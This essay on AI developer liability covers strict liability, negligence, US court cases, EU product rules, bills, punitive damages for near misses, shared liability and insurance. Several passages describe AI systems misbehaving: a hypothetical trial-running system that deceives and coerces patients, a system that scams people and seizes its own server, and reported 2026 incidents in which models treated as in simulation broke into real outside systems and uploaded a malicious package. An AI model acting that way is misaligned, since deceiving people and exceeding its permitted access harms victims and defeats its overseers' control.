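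If victims can prove carelessness only 40 percent of the time, the penalty under negligence falls to $240 million. Strict liability is the stronger deterrent whenever the chance of proving carelessness is below 83 percent. It also makes causation easier to prove, because the victim has to trace the injury to the product rather than to the particular test the developer skipped. In the example with a 10 percent chance of success, removing the need to prove carelessness raises the chance to 25 percent. If the chance of proving causation also rises from 50 to 80 percent, the claim succeeds 40 percent of the time, and a $10 billion harm deters the developer as much as a certain $4 billion penalty would.

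### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, starts from the externality that developers of advanced AI create. Economists often recommend taxing an externality. A tax suits carbon emissions because each tonne does a roughly known amount of harm, while nobody can trace a given flood to a particular emitter. Nobody can say how much risk a particular AI training run adds, but people will often be able to trace an injury to a particular system, which suits a rule that makes the firm pay after harm occurs.

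Weil's main argument against a negligence rule is that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. A firm can follow every recognised practice and still release something dangerous, and the responsible choice may be to wait. A negligence rule gives the firm no reason to wait and little reason to invent better precautions, because a court will ask only about the established ones. Under strict liability, a new safety technique that prevents accidents saves the firm money even if nobody else uses it. Strict liability would also spare courts from deciding what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

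American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and carry a large risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries that result. Weil argues that courts can and should also treat the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody understands as abnormally dangerous.

The argument may be weakest on the word "uncommon". Using a chatbot is very common, so the argument has to rest on training and releasing the most advanced models, which only a few companies do. A judge must also accept that these models carry a large risk even with reasonable care, which people in the field dispute. A legislature could settle both points by statute.

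### Objections and replies

Tort law can make a firm pay for its own accidents, but not for the pressure its speed puts on other firms. Weil accepts that liability works badly when harm follows from a long chain of causes. Suppose Meta publishes a model, rivals learn from it and catch up with OpenAI, and OpenAI responds by rushing out its next system. If that system injures people, they might be able to sue OpenAI, but no court would make Meta pay for speeding up the race.

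The fear that liability would chill innovation has more historical support. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work, Part II* lists U.S. industries that received liability waivers, including rocket launches, cell phone towers and social media. It attributes much of software's dynamism to the industry's long freedom from tort suits and warns that tort liability could bring that dynamism "to a dramatic halt".

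Weil replies that a firm which pays for its risks will hold back only when those risks are comparable to the benefits, and that society should then want it to. That holds if the firm collects most of the benefits, but it may not collect that much. In the three-market example, the firm stays out of the last market because it would earn $20 million there and owe $40 million. If users would have gained $30 million more than they paid, society as a whole loses $10 million when the firm stays out. Weil would subsidise the useful kinds of AI directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, rather than excuse developers from paying for injuries. But choosing the right products to subsidise is no easier than writing good safety rules.

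Another objection is that developers are not best placed to prevent harm. Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed, Part II* points out that the United States has removed or sharply limited the liability of foundational technology suppliers for what users do with their products. A power distributor is still liable if its own badly maintained line damages a house, and the newsletter proposes applying the same distinction to AI.

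The electricity comparison is strongest for ordinary business uses, where a hospital or bank knows far more than the developer about how it will use the system. The developer and its business customers can also shift the cost between them through the price, as Tsoy's model showed. But criminals do not negotiate a price that covers their victims' losses, and they often cannot pay damages. If developers are not liable for misuse, in many such cases nobody is. Weil adds that developers can limit misuse by training a model to refuse some requests and answer others, whereas a gunmaker cannot make a gun that works for self-defence but not for murder.

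Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law as a gap-filler until proper regulation arrives, partly because its doctrines may evolve too slowly. AI companies release new models every few months, while a lawsuit can take years. Delay also reduces what damages cost a firm in today's money. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a $1 billion payment due in five years is equivalent to about $620 million now.

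Weil largely grants the point about courts and replies that legislatures should write the rule in advance. Firms respond to the damages they expect, so a clear statute could change their behaviour before anyone has won a case. In a separate exchange published by LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil and a critic named Frazier agree that governments know little about managing AI risk. Weil treats this common argument for caution as a reason to prefer liability, which leaves the decision to companies that know more.

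Weil also acknowledges that developers might move to countries with weaker rules, and that a victim may not be able to enforce a judgment against a foreign company with no local assets.

### What American courts have decided

Goldman reports that the Florida court treated Character.AI as a product only where Garcia's claims concerned faults in the app's design, and not the ideas its characters expressed. The missing age checks and reporting tools counted as possible defects.

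The court also allowed Garcia's case against Google to go ahead and let her argue that Google had made a component of a defective product. She alleged that the underlying model had originated at Google and that Google had helped integrate it into the app. The court dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

Goldman thinks there is no real line between an app's design and its content, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app says. Goldman is more worried about the component ruling. If it means a model's maker can be strictly liable for whatever other companies build on it, makers may stop offering their models to outside developers, which would concentrate the industry further.

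The court decided only that the case could proceed, and it assumed that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties settled in January 2026, before a trial could test those allegations or an appeals court could review the law. Other courts don't have to follow the reasoning, so a developer still has little evidence for estimating its chance of losing a similar case.

Families have also sued OpenAI. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, filed a wrongful-death suit in San Francisco that combined negligence with product liability claims for defective design and failure to warn. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI moved up the 2024 release of GPT-4o to beat a Google launch and compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. A court that accepted that account would be holding a developer liable for cutting safety testing to beat a competitor.

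OpenAI filed its answer that November, using several of the defences described above. It denied that ChatGPT had caused the death, said the teenager had misused the product, and cited terms that forbid minors from using it without a parent's consent and forbid anyone from using it for self-harm. It also said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025, four of them over deaths by suicide. In December, the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her and then himself, filed a claim alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. Adams had not agreed to ChatGPT's terms of service, so the case comes closer than the others to a pure externality. It also raises the question of when a user's crime breaks the chain of causation.

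### Europe's new product rules

European victims will soon have less to prove. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. The directive, which replaces one from 1985, expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

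An injured person need not prove carelessness, but must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The company may then try to prove otherwise.
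- A company cannot escape by contract, and its liability does not shrink because a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage.

These rules affect the discount by changing a claim's chance of success. A claim with a 10 percent chance under ordinary proof could have a much better one if the company must disclose its files or disprove a presumption. How much better will depend on how national courts apply the rules.

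Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data. A company shut down by a cyberattack therefore cannot claim. Developers have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state removes that defence. It might well cover an unexpected failure in a new model.

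In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive. In claims that depend on proving fault, it would have let courts presume that a developer's breach of its duties had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the product rules therefore still fall under each country's ordinary law, which usually requires the claimant to prove fault and causation.

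### Bills that would raise or lower the exposure

American legislators have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let victims bring product liability claims under federal law. This would settle whether AI systems are products, a question the Florida court answered only in part.

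The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give AI developers a safe harbour from some lawsuits. If a doctor, lawyer or other professional used an AI tool and its errors harmed a client, the client could not sue a developer that had published specified information about the model, unless the developer had been reckless. The professional would still be liable. For those uses, publishing the information would reduce a developer's expected damages to close to zero, however dangerous the model was.

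Congress has granted broader shields before. Weil cites a 2005 federal law that protects gun manufacturers and dealers from liability for crimes committed with their products. With a similar shield, AI developers would not have to consider liability for misuse at all.

Opponents of new AI rules are divided on liability. Some rely on existing law, and so on lawsuits that other proposals would restrict. When several AI company leaders backed a slowdown in September 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, told them to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* also calls for courts to apply existing law consistently, without special rules that treat AI as suspect. A draft statute in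 Ball (2025), *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would reinforce the common law, the rules judges develop case by case, and add a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary state regulation.

Preemption, the override of state law by federal law, matters because American tort law is mostly state law. A federal statute that displaced state claims without creating a substitute would reduce a developer's expected damages to zero, even if its text did not refer to liability.

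Anthropic's position on developer liability has shifted. Weil quotes a 2024 letter on a California safety bill in which the company accepted that a developer should share liability for an actual catastrophe if its safety plan had fallen short of best practices and this had contributed materially to the disaster. That is close to a negligence standard, and Weil objected that best practices may not be good enough. Anthropic (2026) went further in one respect in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, which said that complying with federal safety rules should not give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption against liability under state law.

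In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would override state laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois but spare others, such as child safety laws, according to Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability" and that its threshold for catastrophic risk does not absolve companies (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). By his account, people injured by an AI system could still sue for damages in state courts.

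The draft gives developers more protection against having a model stopped. It would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk, according to Hashim, and the federal Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block one. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thinks this would probably make such an order harder to obtain than it is now. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has promised to rewrite part of the text. If Han and colleagues are right that in a short race a penalty deters mainly by slowing a firm down, the draft restricts the stronger sanction, stopping a model, and keeps the weaker one, money paid later.

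Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a limit on the industry's overall pace. Liability is not among them, but the proposals could still help plaintiffs. The first would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or deploying it internally, and to disclose serious incidents (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A risk assessment that named a danger before the release would be strong evidence that the developer had foreseen it.

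## Charging firms for disasters they could not pay for

A court can order a company to pay any sum, but it can collect only what the company has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could award. Suppose an AI developer owns $130 billion and faces a 5 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $6.5 billion, or 5 percent of what it owns. The other $43.5 billion of expected harm does not deter it, even if every victim is certain to win in court.

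The cap distorts the firm's choice of precautions. Cutting the chance of disaster from 5 to 4 percent would spare the public $10 billion of expected harm but save the firm only $1.3 billion, so the firm would refuse to spend more than that on the precaution. At a 5 percent risk, shrinking the disaster from $1 trillion to $200 billion would spare the public $40 billion of expected harm but save the firm nothing, since either disaster would bankrupt it. As Weil wrote in the magazine Noema, such a company has "no further reason to care about additional increases in the potential harm". In the $100 billion race, this firm's expected liability would rise by the lower threshold of $28.6 billion only if cutting safety raised the risk of disaster by 22 percentage points.

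### What Character.AI's creditors can collect

Character Technologies, the company that Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. It held an auction in early December and announced the winners in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid over $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models. Disney bid $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company holds. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

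The two bids total about 5 percent of the 2023 valuation. Only $24.7 million of the bid for the platform is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Adding all of Disney's $20 million brings that to $44.7 million, less than the company's debts, which exceed $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

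Families who say that the chatbots pushed their children to suicide or self-harm have sued the company. The company wants to sell its assets free and clear of all claims, according to a court notice reproduced in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). After such a sale, claimants normally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds, not from the new owner. Injury claims are also normally paid after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy.

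The case is weaker evidence on whether lawsuits can bring a company down. The chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026), but Koebler reports that the court papers also say the business was unsustainable even without its legal costs. The case does show that a startup's valuation is a poor guide to what its victims could collect. Garcia had also sued Google, and a victim who can collect from a richer partner does not depend on the startup's assets.

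### Which developers could pay

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers an award of $20 billion, about the most Trout thinks a company could insure. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, since each has yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions. Smaller developers might not be able to, because their assets are mostly algorithms, brands and skilled staff, and California law lets the staff leave for a competitor. In mid-2025 Trout put annualised revenue at about $30 million for Mistral, $100 million for Cohere and $2 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money if the award had not deterred investors.

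The Anthropic figure is badly out of date. The company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that pace it takes in $20 billion in under four months. But it made an operating loss in the quarter and disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments. If it went bankrupt, suppliers with broken contracts would compete with victims for its assets. The giants have less spare cash too. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that construction has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, though $20 billion is still small next to what they own. Trout expected the startups to end up either very judgment-proof or hardly at all. Character.AI now fits the first description fairly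 well, and Anthropic the second.

Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, had earlier treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main distortion and was surprised to conclude that it is not. The standard model counts a firm's current assets but not the future profits it would lose in bankruptcy. Trout guesses that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. Trout gives at least as much weight to the race for market share, how easily rivals can copy safety research, the overconfidence of young companies, and the damage one firm's accident would do to every firm's reputation.

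That conclusion holds for awards of about $20 billion, but catastrophes could cost far more. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimated costs of $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the coronavirus pandemic in the United States. The richest technology companies could probably pay for a disaster on the scale of Katrina, but none could pay for one on the scale of the pandemic.

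### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging the firm after a near miss, an incident with limited harm that could easily have become a catastrophe. At that point the victims can still sue and the firm can still pay. The court would add punitive damages for the much larger harm the firm risked.

Weil imagines a company that uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces patients, some of whom fall ill and sue. The developer presumably would not have released the system without believing that it would respect its makers' intentions. But the developer could not have been sure that the failure would stop at a few hundred patients.

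Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- **N** is the expected harm from disasters too large for any court to collect on, as a reasonable developer would have estimated it when training or releasing the system.
- **CP** is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and **CT** is the total compensation that the firm could expect to owe everyone.
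- **EP** measures how far preventing this kind of injury would also prevent catastrophe. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2.
- **EA** is the average of the same measure over all the injuries.

Suppose the trial system does $1 billion of ordinary harm. Patients it deceived lose $400 million, and patients given wrong doses because of its arithmetic errors lose $600 million. EP is 1 for deception and 0.1 for arithmetic errors, so the average EP, weighted by damages, is 0.46. Suppose also that releasing the system carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, roughly the value US regulators use, N is $1 billion.

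A deceived patient who lost $1 million would receive $2.17 million in punitive damages, while a patient who lost the same amount through a wrong dose would receive $217,000. In total, the deceived patients would receive $870 million and the others $130 million, which adds up to N.

If the firm fixed only the arithmetic, it would owe less compensation but almost the same punitive damages, because the catastrophic risk would hardly have changed. Making the system less inclined to deceive people would reduce both. Weil also proposes diverting part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund (Weil 2024, abstract).

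The result is extremely sensitive to small probabilities. Weil gives the example of a 1 in a million chance of human extinction. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion. Adding this $80 billion to N raises the deceived patient's punitive damages from $2.17 million to $176 million.

### Whether the firm could pay the award

The worked case assumes that a near miss will happen. If the chance of one is only 10 percent, the award has to be ten times N for the firm to expect to pay N. The formula can produce this multiple if CT is the compensation the firm expected to owe before release, because a $1 billion injury with a 10 percent chance has an expected cost of $100 million. Weil, however, suggests that a court could estimate the harm the system has actually done, since the firm would presumably withdraw it after the first failure.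 The award would then equal N, and the firm would have expected to pay only a tenth of N.

A larger award helps only while the firm can pay it. Take the firm with $130 billion and a 5 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster. It leaves $43.5 billion of expected harm uncovered, and punitive damages would have to make that up. Suppose it has a near miss, a catastrophe or neither, and ignore ordinary compensation for the near miss:

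| Chance of a near miss | Award needed | Firm's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $54bn | $50bn |
| 50% | $87bn | $50bn |
| 20% | $218bn | $32.5bn |
| 10% | $435bn | $19.5bn |
| 1% | $4,350bn | $7.8bn |

The firm bears the full $50 billion only if a near miss is at least about 33 percent likely. If cutting safety created all of these risks, the chance of a near miss would have to be 17 percent to reach the lower threshold in the $100 billion race and 26 percent to reach the upper one. At lower probabilities, the firm is again judgment-proof because it cannot pay the punitive award required.

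Weil would also require developers of advanced systems to carry liability insurance. In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says policies tend to be capped at around $10 billion. An extra $10 billion of coverage would raise the expected cost in the table's 10 percent row by only $1.5 billion.

The formula also needs a cut-off between harms that ordinary damages can cover and harms that belong in N. Weil's article set it at $1 trillion. Under that cut-off, the firm in the table would owe no punitive damages for risking a disaster of just under $1 trillion, although it could pay only about 13 percent of the damages. In the interview, Weil prefers to start with a low cut-off and raise it for any firm that proves it can buy more insurance.

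### Juries, experts and a fixed formula

A jury would have to estimate N, and Weil proposes calculating it from tests of the model. For each route to catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the probability that the model is capable of taking it, and another the probability that it would do so if capable. Multiplying these probabilities by the size of the harm, then adding the results for all the routes, gives a lower limit for N, because the testers may have missed some routes.

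Experts for both sides would then argue over the estimate, and they could disagree widely. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event caused by AI at 5 percent, and a tenth put it at 25 percent or more. Those answers concern AI as a whole, but the jury would need to estimate the risk from one system as of the day its developer released it.

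Weil replies that juries can be inaccurate as long as they are not biased, because firms respond to the average award they expect. This is true only of firms that could pay every award. Suppose N is $100 billion and juries are equally likely to award $20 billion or $180 billion. The average award equals N, but a firm with $130 billion would pay either $20 billion or $130 billion, an average of $75 billion. Weil also points out that a regulator who writes safety rules has to judge the size of the risk too.

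In *Foom Liability*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a way to leave juries less discretion. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that its makers lose control of it. Hanson would set damages at (M + H) × F^k, where H is the harm to the victims, lawmakers choose M and F, and k is how many of eight conditions helped cause the harm. The conditions are that the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, handled a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had a negligent monitor, changed its values greatly, fought its owner for control, or stole property.

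With M at $10 million and F at 3, a clinical trial that did $10 million of harm and met three of the conditions would cost the firm $540 million. If it met all eight, it would cost $131 billion. Each extra condition triples the amount, so the two sides would fight over every one. Weil objects in the interview that many of the conditions are matters of degree and that nothing justifies giving them equal weight. But Weil sees value in a formula that leaves less to discretion, and says a legislature could write one into law if its inputs were easier to estimate.

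American courts could not apply either formula today. They generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. In the worked case, the $2.17 million award would pass that test but the $176 million award would not. Weil does not expect judges to change the doctrine. Two prominent scholars, Polinsky and Shavell, argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for injurers who are never caught, but courts did not follow them. State legislatures could drop the recklessness requirement, and Weil thinks a statute warning companies in advance might satisfy some of the constitutional concern.

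### Near misses that firms hide, prevent or never have

A firm that expects to pay billions for a near miss has a strong reason to keep it secret. Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning suggests raising the award to make up for the cases that stay hidden. If only a quarter of near misses come to light, each award would be four times as large. But a larger award gives the firm more reason to hide a near miss, and is more likely to exceed what the firm owns.

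A firm could also prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. Suppose a $50 million filter would stop every small, visible failure but leave the catastrophic risk unchanged, while $5 billion of research would halve that risk. If N is $81 billion and a near miss is otherwise certain, the filter saves the firm the whole award and the research saves half of it, so the firm will buy the filter. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* concedes this danger and answers that the formula should put heavy weight on EP. That helps when some injuries still occur, but if the filter stops them all, nobody has a claim and no court will apply the formula.

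Some disasters may give no warning. Hanson thinks there are probably many near misses for every extreme scenario, such as a system that tries to hide its plans and fails. Weil describes a similar case, in which a system scams people online to gather resources and takes over the server it runs on before its operators shut it down. Filan worries that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. If so, near misses would become rarer as systems became more dangerous.

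Weil points out that firms respond to the liability they expect, so a credible rule could work even if no case ever reached court. But executives who think a near miss is unlikely will not expect to pay for one. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that punitive damages would not reduce risks of this kind and that other policies would be needed to reduce them.

### The 2026 break-ins

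Several AI companies have had accidents that resemble Weil's near misses. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), says the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

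Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

Some features of these cases suit a near-miss rule. The victims can trace the harm to a particular model and company, and the company has admitted what happened. Three developers reported such incidents within a few months, so near misses of this type do not seem rare. A court could therefore spread N over several awards that firms could afford.

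The size of the award is much harder to settle. Suppose the victims of one developer spent $2 million on investigations and repairs. If a jury decided that the developer had run a 1 in a million risk of a $10 trillion disaster, N would be $10 million, or less than two hours of Anthropic's revenue. If the jury put the risk at 1 in 10,000, N would be $1 billion, which is about five days of Anthropic's revenue and 500 times the victims' compensation.

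The jury would also have to choose EP, which depends on the precaution it has in mind. Disconnecting the test machines from the internet would have prevented the break-ins cheaply, but would do nothing about the same model after its release. Training the model to stop when its surroundings look real would reduce the risk both in testing and after release. A firm that wants to avoid the next award will probably start by disconnecting the machines, because that is cheaper, so a realistic EP may be low.

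Under current American law, victims would probably not receive punitive damages. Anthropic described the models' behavior as reckless, but the company's mistake of connecting a test to the internet looks more like ordinary carelessness. Victims whose losses were purely financial might not even be compensated for those losses.

A near-miss rule could also do harm here. These accidents happened during tests of how dangerous the models were, and a developer facing a $1 billion award might run fewer or less realistic tests. It might also fail to report a break-in that the victim had not noticed. To work in such cases, the rule would need to come with a legal duty to report incidents and a penalty for concealment larger than the award.

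### Making rivals pay the remainder

Friedman, then a law student, proposed keeping the award the same but making other firms share it. If a frontier AI firm caused a catastrophe and could not cover the damages, the other frontier firms would have to pay the rest. American states do something similar when an insurer fails, through guaranty associations that its competitors fund. Each firm's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated by a formula from measures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

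Suppose the firm with $130 billion causes the $1 trillion disaster. It pays all it has, leaving $870 billion unpaid. If four other firms split the rest in shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, they owe $348 billion, $261 billion, $174 billion and $87 billion. Most developers could not pay such sums, so the victims of a disaster this large would still not be fully compensated.

The plan leaves the careless firm's own expected bill at $6.5 billion, so any extra deterrence has to come from its rivals. Reducing its risk from 5 to 4 percent would be worth $1.3 billion to the firm and $8.7 billion to the other four, if they could pay their shares. The total of $10 billion is exactly what the precaution is worth to the public. Friedman expects the firms to respond by monitoring one another, agreeing on safety practices and outside audits, and setting up a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American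 law firms have done. They would also have a reason to share tools for controlling AI systems, which are hard to profit from because rivals can copy them.

Monitoring has a free-rider problem, because a firm that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. If inspections cost $4 billion and cut the risk by 1 percentage point, the firm with the largest share would gain only $3.5 billion, so it would not pay for them alone. The four firms would gain by splitting the cost, but each would prefer the others to pay. They would therefore need a binding agreement, which would risk breaking antitrust law. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive, because courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. The exemption would have to be narrow, since firms that meet to discuss the pace of releases could also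 discuss prices or ways to keep out newcomers.

Friedman also considers moral hazard, the weakening of care that follows when someone else bears the loss. The most direct protection is to make the responsible firm pay everything it can before its rivals pay anything. Friedman hesitates to require this, because the firm might be close to a safety breakthrough, or its staff and technology might pass to someone less scrupulous. But any developer could make that argument about itself. Another option is to treat the rivals' money as a loan that the responsible firm must repay. The risk formula is a weaker protection than it seems, because it uses computing power, model size and revenue, which measure how big a firm is, so a firm that skipped its safety tests would owe the same share.

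The effect on racing depends on whether the firms cooperate. In the $100 billion race, suppose the loser expects to pay $10 billion towards the disasters of a winner that cut safety. Losing to a careless rival is now worse, so the upper threshold rises from $40 billion to $44 billion. The lower threshold stays at $28.6 billion, because the loser pays nothing if the winner was careful. Without an agreement, a firm that expects its rival to cut safety therefore has slightly more reason to do the same. But shared liability also gives the firms more to gain from agreeing to keep safety. At an expected disaster cost of $40 billion, each firm gets $25 billion if both cut safety, down from $30 billion without shared liability, and still gets $50 billion if both keep it.

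Friedman's plan also depends on victims winning in court. If liability is certain, the firm with the largest share faces an expected bill of $17.4 billion for its rival's 5 percent risk. If victims have only a 10 percent chance of winning, the expected bill falls to $1.7 billion, and the firm has less financial reason to care what its rival does.

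## What insurers do with AI risk, and when their pricing improves safety

Trout cites an estimate that liability insurers make 90 percent of all payments to tort victims. How much moral hazard this creates depends largely on whether insurers can tell careful firms from careless ones and treat them differently.

### One firm and two premiums

In the earlier example, a $10 billion accident is 1 percent likely if a developer keeps its safety measures and 6 percent likely if it cuts them. If victims always win in court and the developer has no insurance, cutting safety raises its expected liability by $500 million, from $100 million to $600 million.

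Now suppose an insurer offers to cover the whole loss without checking whether the firm skips its tests. The insurer considers both possibilities equally likely, so it charges $350 million, the average of the two expected losses. The firm pays the same premium whether or not it skips the tests, so it no longer faces a financial penalty for skipping them.

Another insurer inspects the firm and charges $100 million a year if it maintains safety and $600 million if it cuts safety. This risk-rated premium, which depends on how safely the firm behaves, restores the whole $500 million penalty for cutting safety, which the firm would pay every year instead of once after a disaster.

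An insurer that charges a flat premium can still restore part of the penalty. It can set a deductible, the part of a loss that the firm pays itself, and it can refuse to pay if the firm has broken a safety condition in the policy. The table assumes a $2 billion deductible and an insurer that proves half of all breaches of its condition.

| Arrangement | Firm's expected cost if it keeps safety | Firm's expected cost if it cuts safety | Penalty for cutting |
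|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $100m | $600m | $500m |
| Flat premium | $350m | $350m | $0 |
| Flat premium with a deductible | $300m | $400m | $100m |
| Flat premium with a safety condition | $200m | $500m | $300m |
| Risk-rated premium | $100m | $600m | $500m |

Risk rating works only as well as the inspections behind it. If inspectors notice 40 percent of skipped tests, the expected penalty from the higher premium is at most $200 million.

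None of these arrangements deters the firm more than having no insurance, unless the firm could not pay the damages in full. Suppose it owns only $4 billion. Uninsured, it expects to lose $40 million with the safety measures and $240 million without them, so the penalty for skipping them is only $200 million. A law requiring it to buy full cover would raise the penalty to $500 million if the premium were risk-rated, but reduce it to zero if the premium were flat. The firm would not buy full cover voluntarily, because even with the safety measures the premium would be $100 million, more than the $40 million it expects to lose uninsured.

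These sums are far below what the $100 billion race requires. A company could buy at most about $20 billion of cover. Even on that amount, five extra percentage points of risk add only $1 billion to a fair premium, and the lower threshold is $28.6 billion. Trout accepts that accurate premiums alone would not correct the distortions caused by the first-mover advantage, because each firm would face the same trade-off as before. To slow a race, insurers would have to use other means.

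### What insurers can do besides set a price

Once an insurer has sold a policy, it keeps the money it would have paid out on every claim it prevents. Trout lists several ways insurers try to prevent claims, drawing on a survey of insurers' methods by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue.

Some American car insurers offer possible discounts to drivers who let the insurer monitor their driving. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, and those who accepted then became 30 percent safer. Insurers also set conditions for coverage. Some cyber insurers require companies to use multi-factor authentication, which asks for further proof of identity besides a password. An AI insurer could similarly require protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads.

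Insurers sometimes also pay for safety research. American car insurers fund an institute that tested how well cars protect people in a crash long before the federal safety agency did. Insurers also lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory. They could cooperate because a few companies sold most of the policies and all of them gained from fewer injuries.

Refusing to insure a developer is an insurer's strongest tool, but only if the law requires insurance. A developer that cannot buy voluntary insurance can release its model anyway. If it needed insurance before release, a refusal would delay the release, and in Han and colleagues' model of a short race, lost time deters developers more than lost money.

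A liability insurer can also save money by helping its customers avoid blame. It may hire lawyers who keep damaging findings hidden, or advise a company to adopt procedures mainly because they will look good in court. Negligence rules make avoiding blame more attractive, since courts judge a firm partly by what the rest of its industry does. An insurer that covers the whole industry would owe less if every firm's precautions stayed modest. Trout therefore thinks insurance improves safety most under clear, strict liability, where the insurer saves money mainly by preventing accidents.

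### Trout's test

Trout proposes two steps for deciding whether insurance will reduce harm in a particular industry. The first is to ask what leads firms to take too little care. If courts and customers already made every firm careful, insurance could only weaken the firms' incentive to take care.

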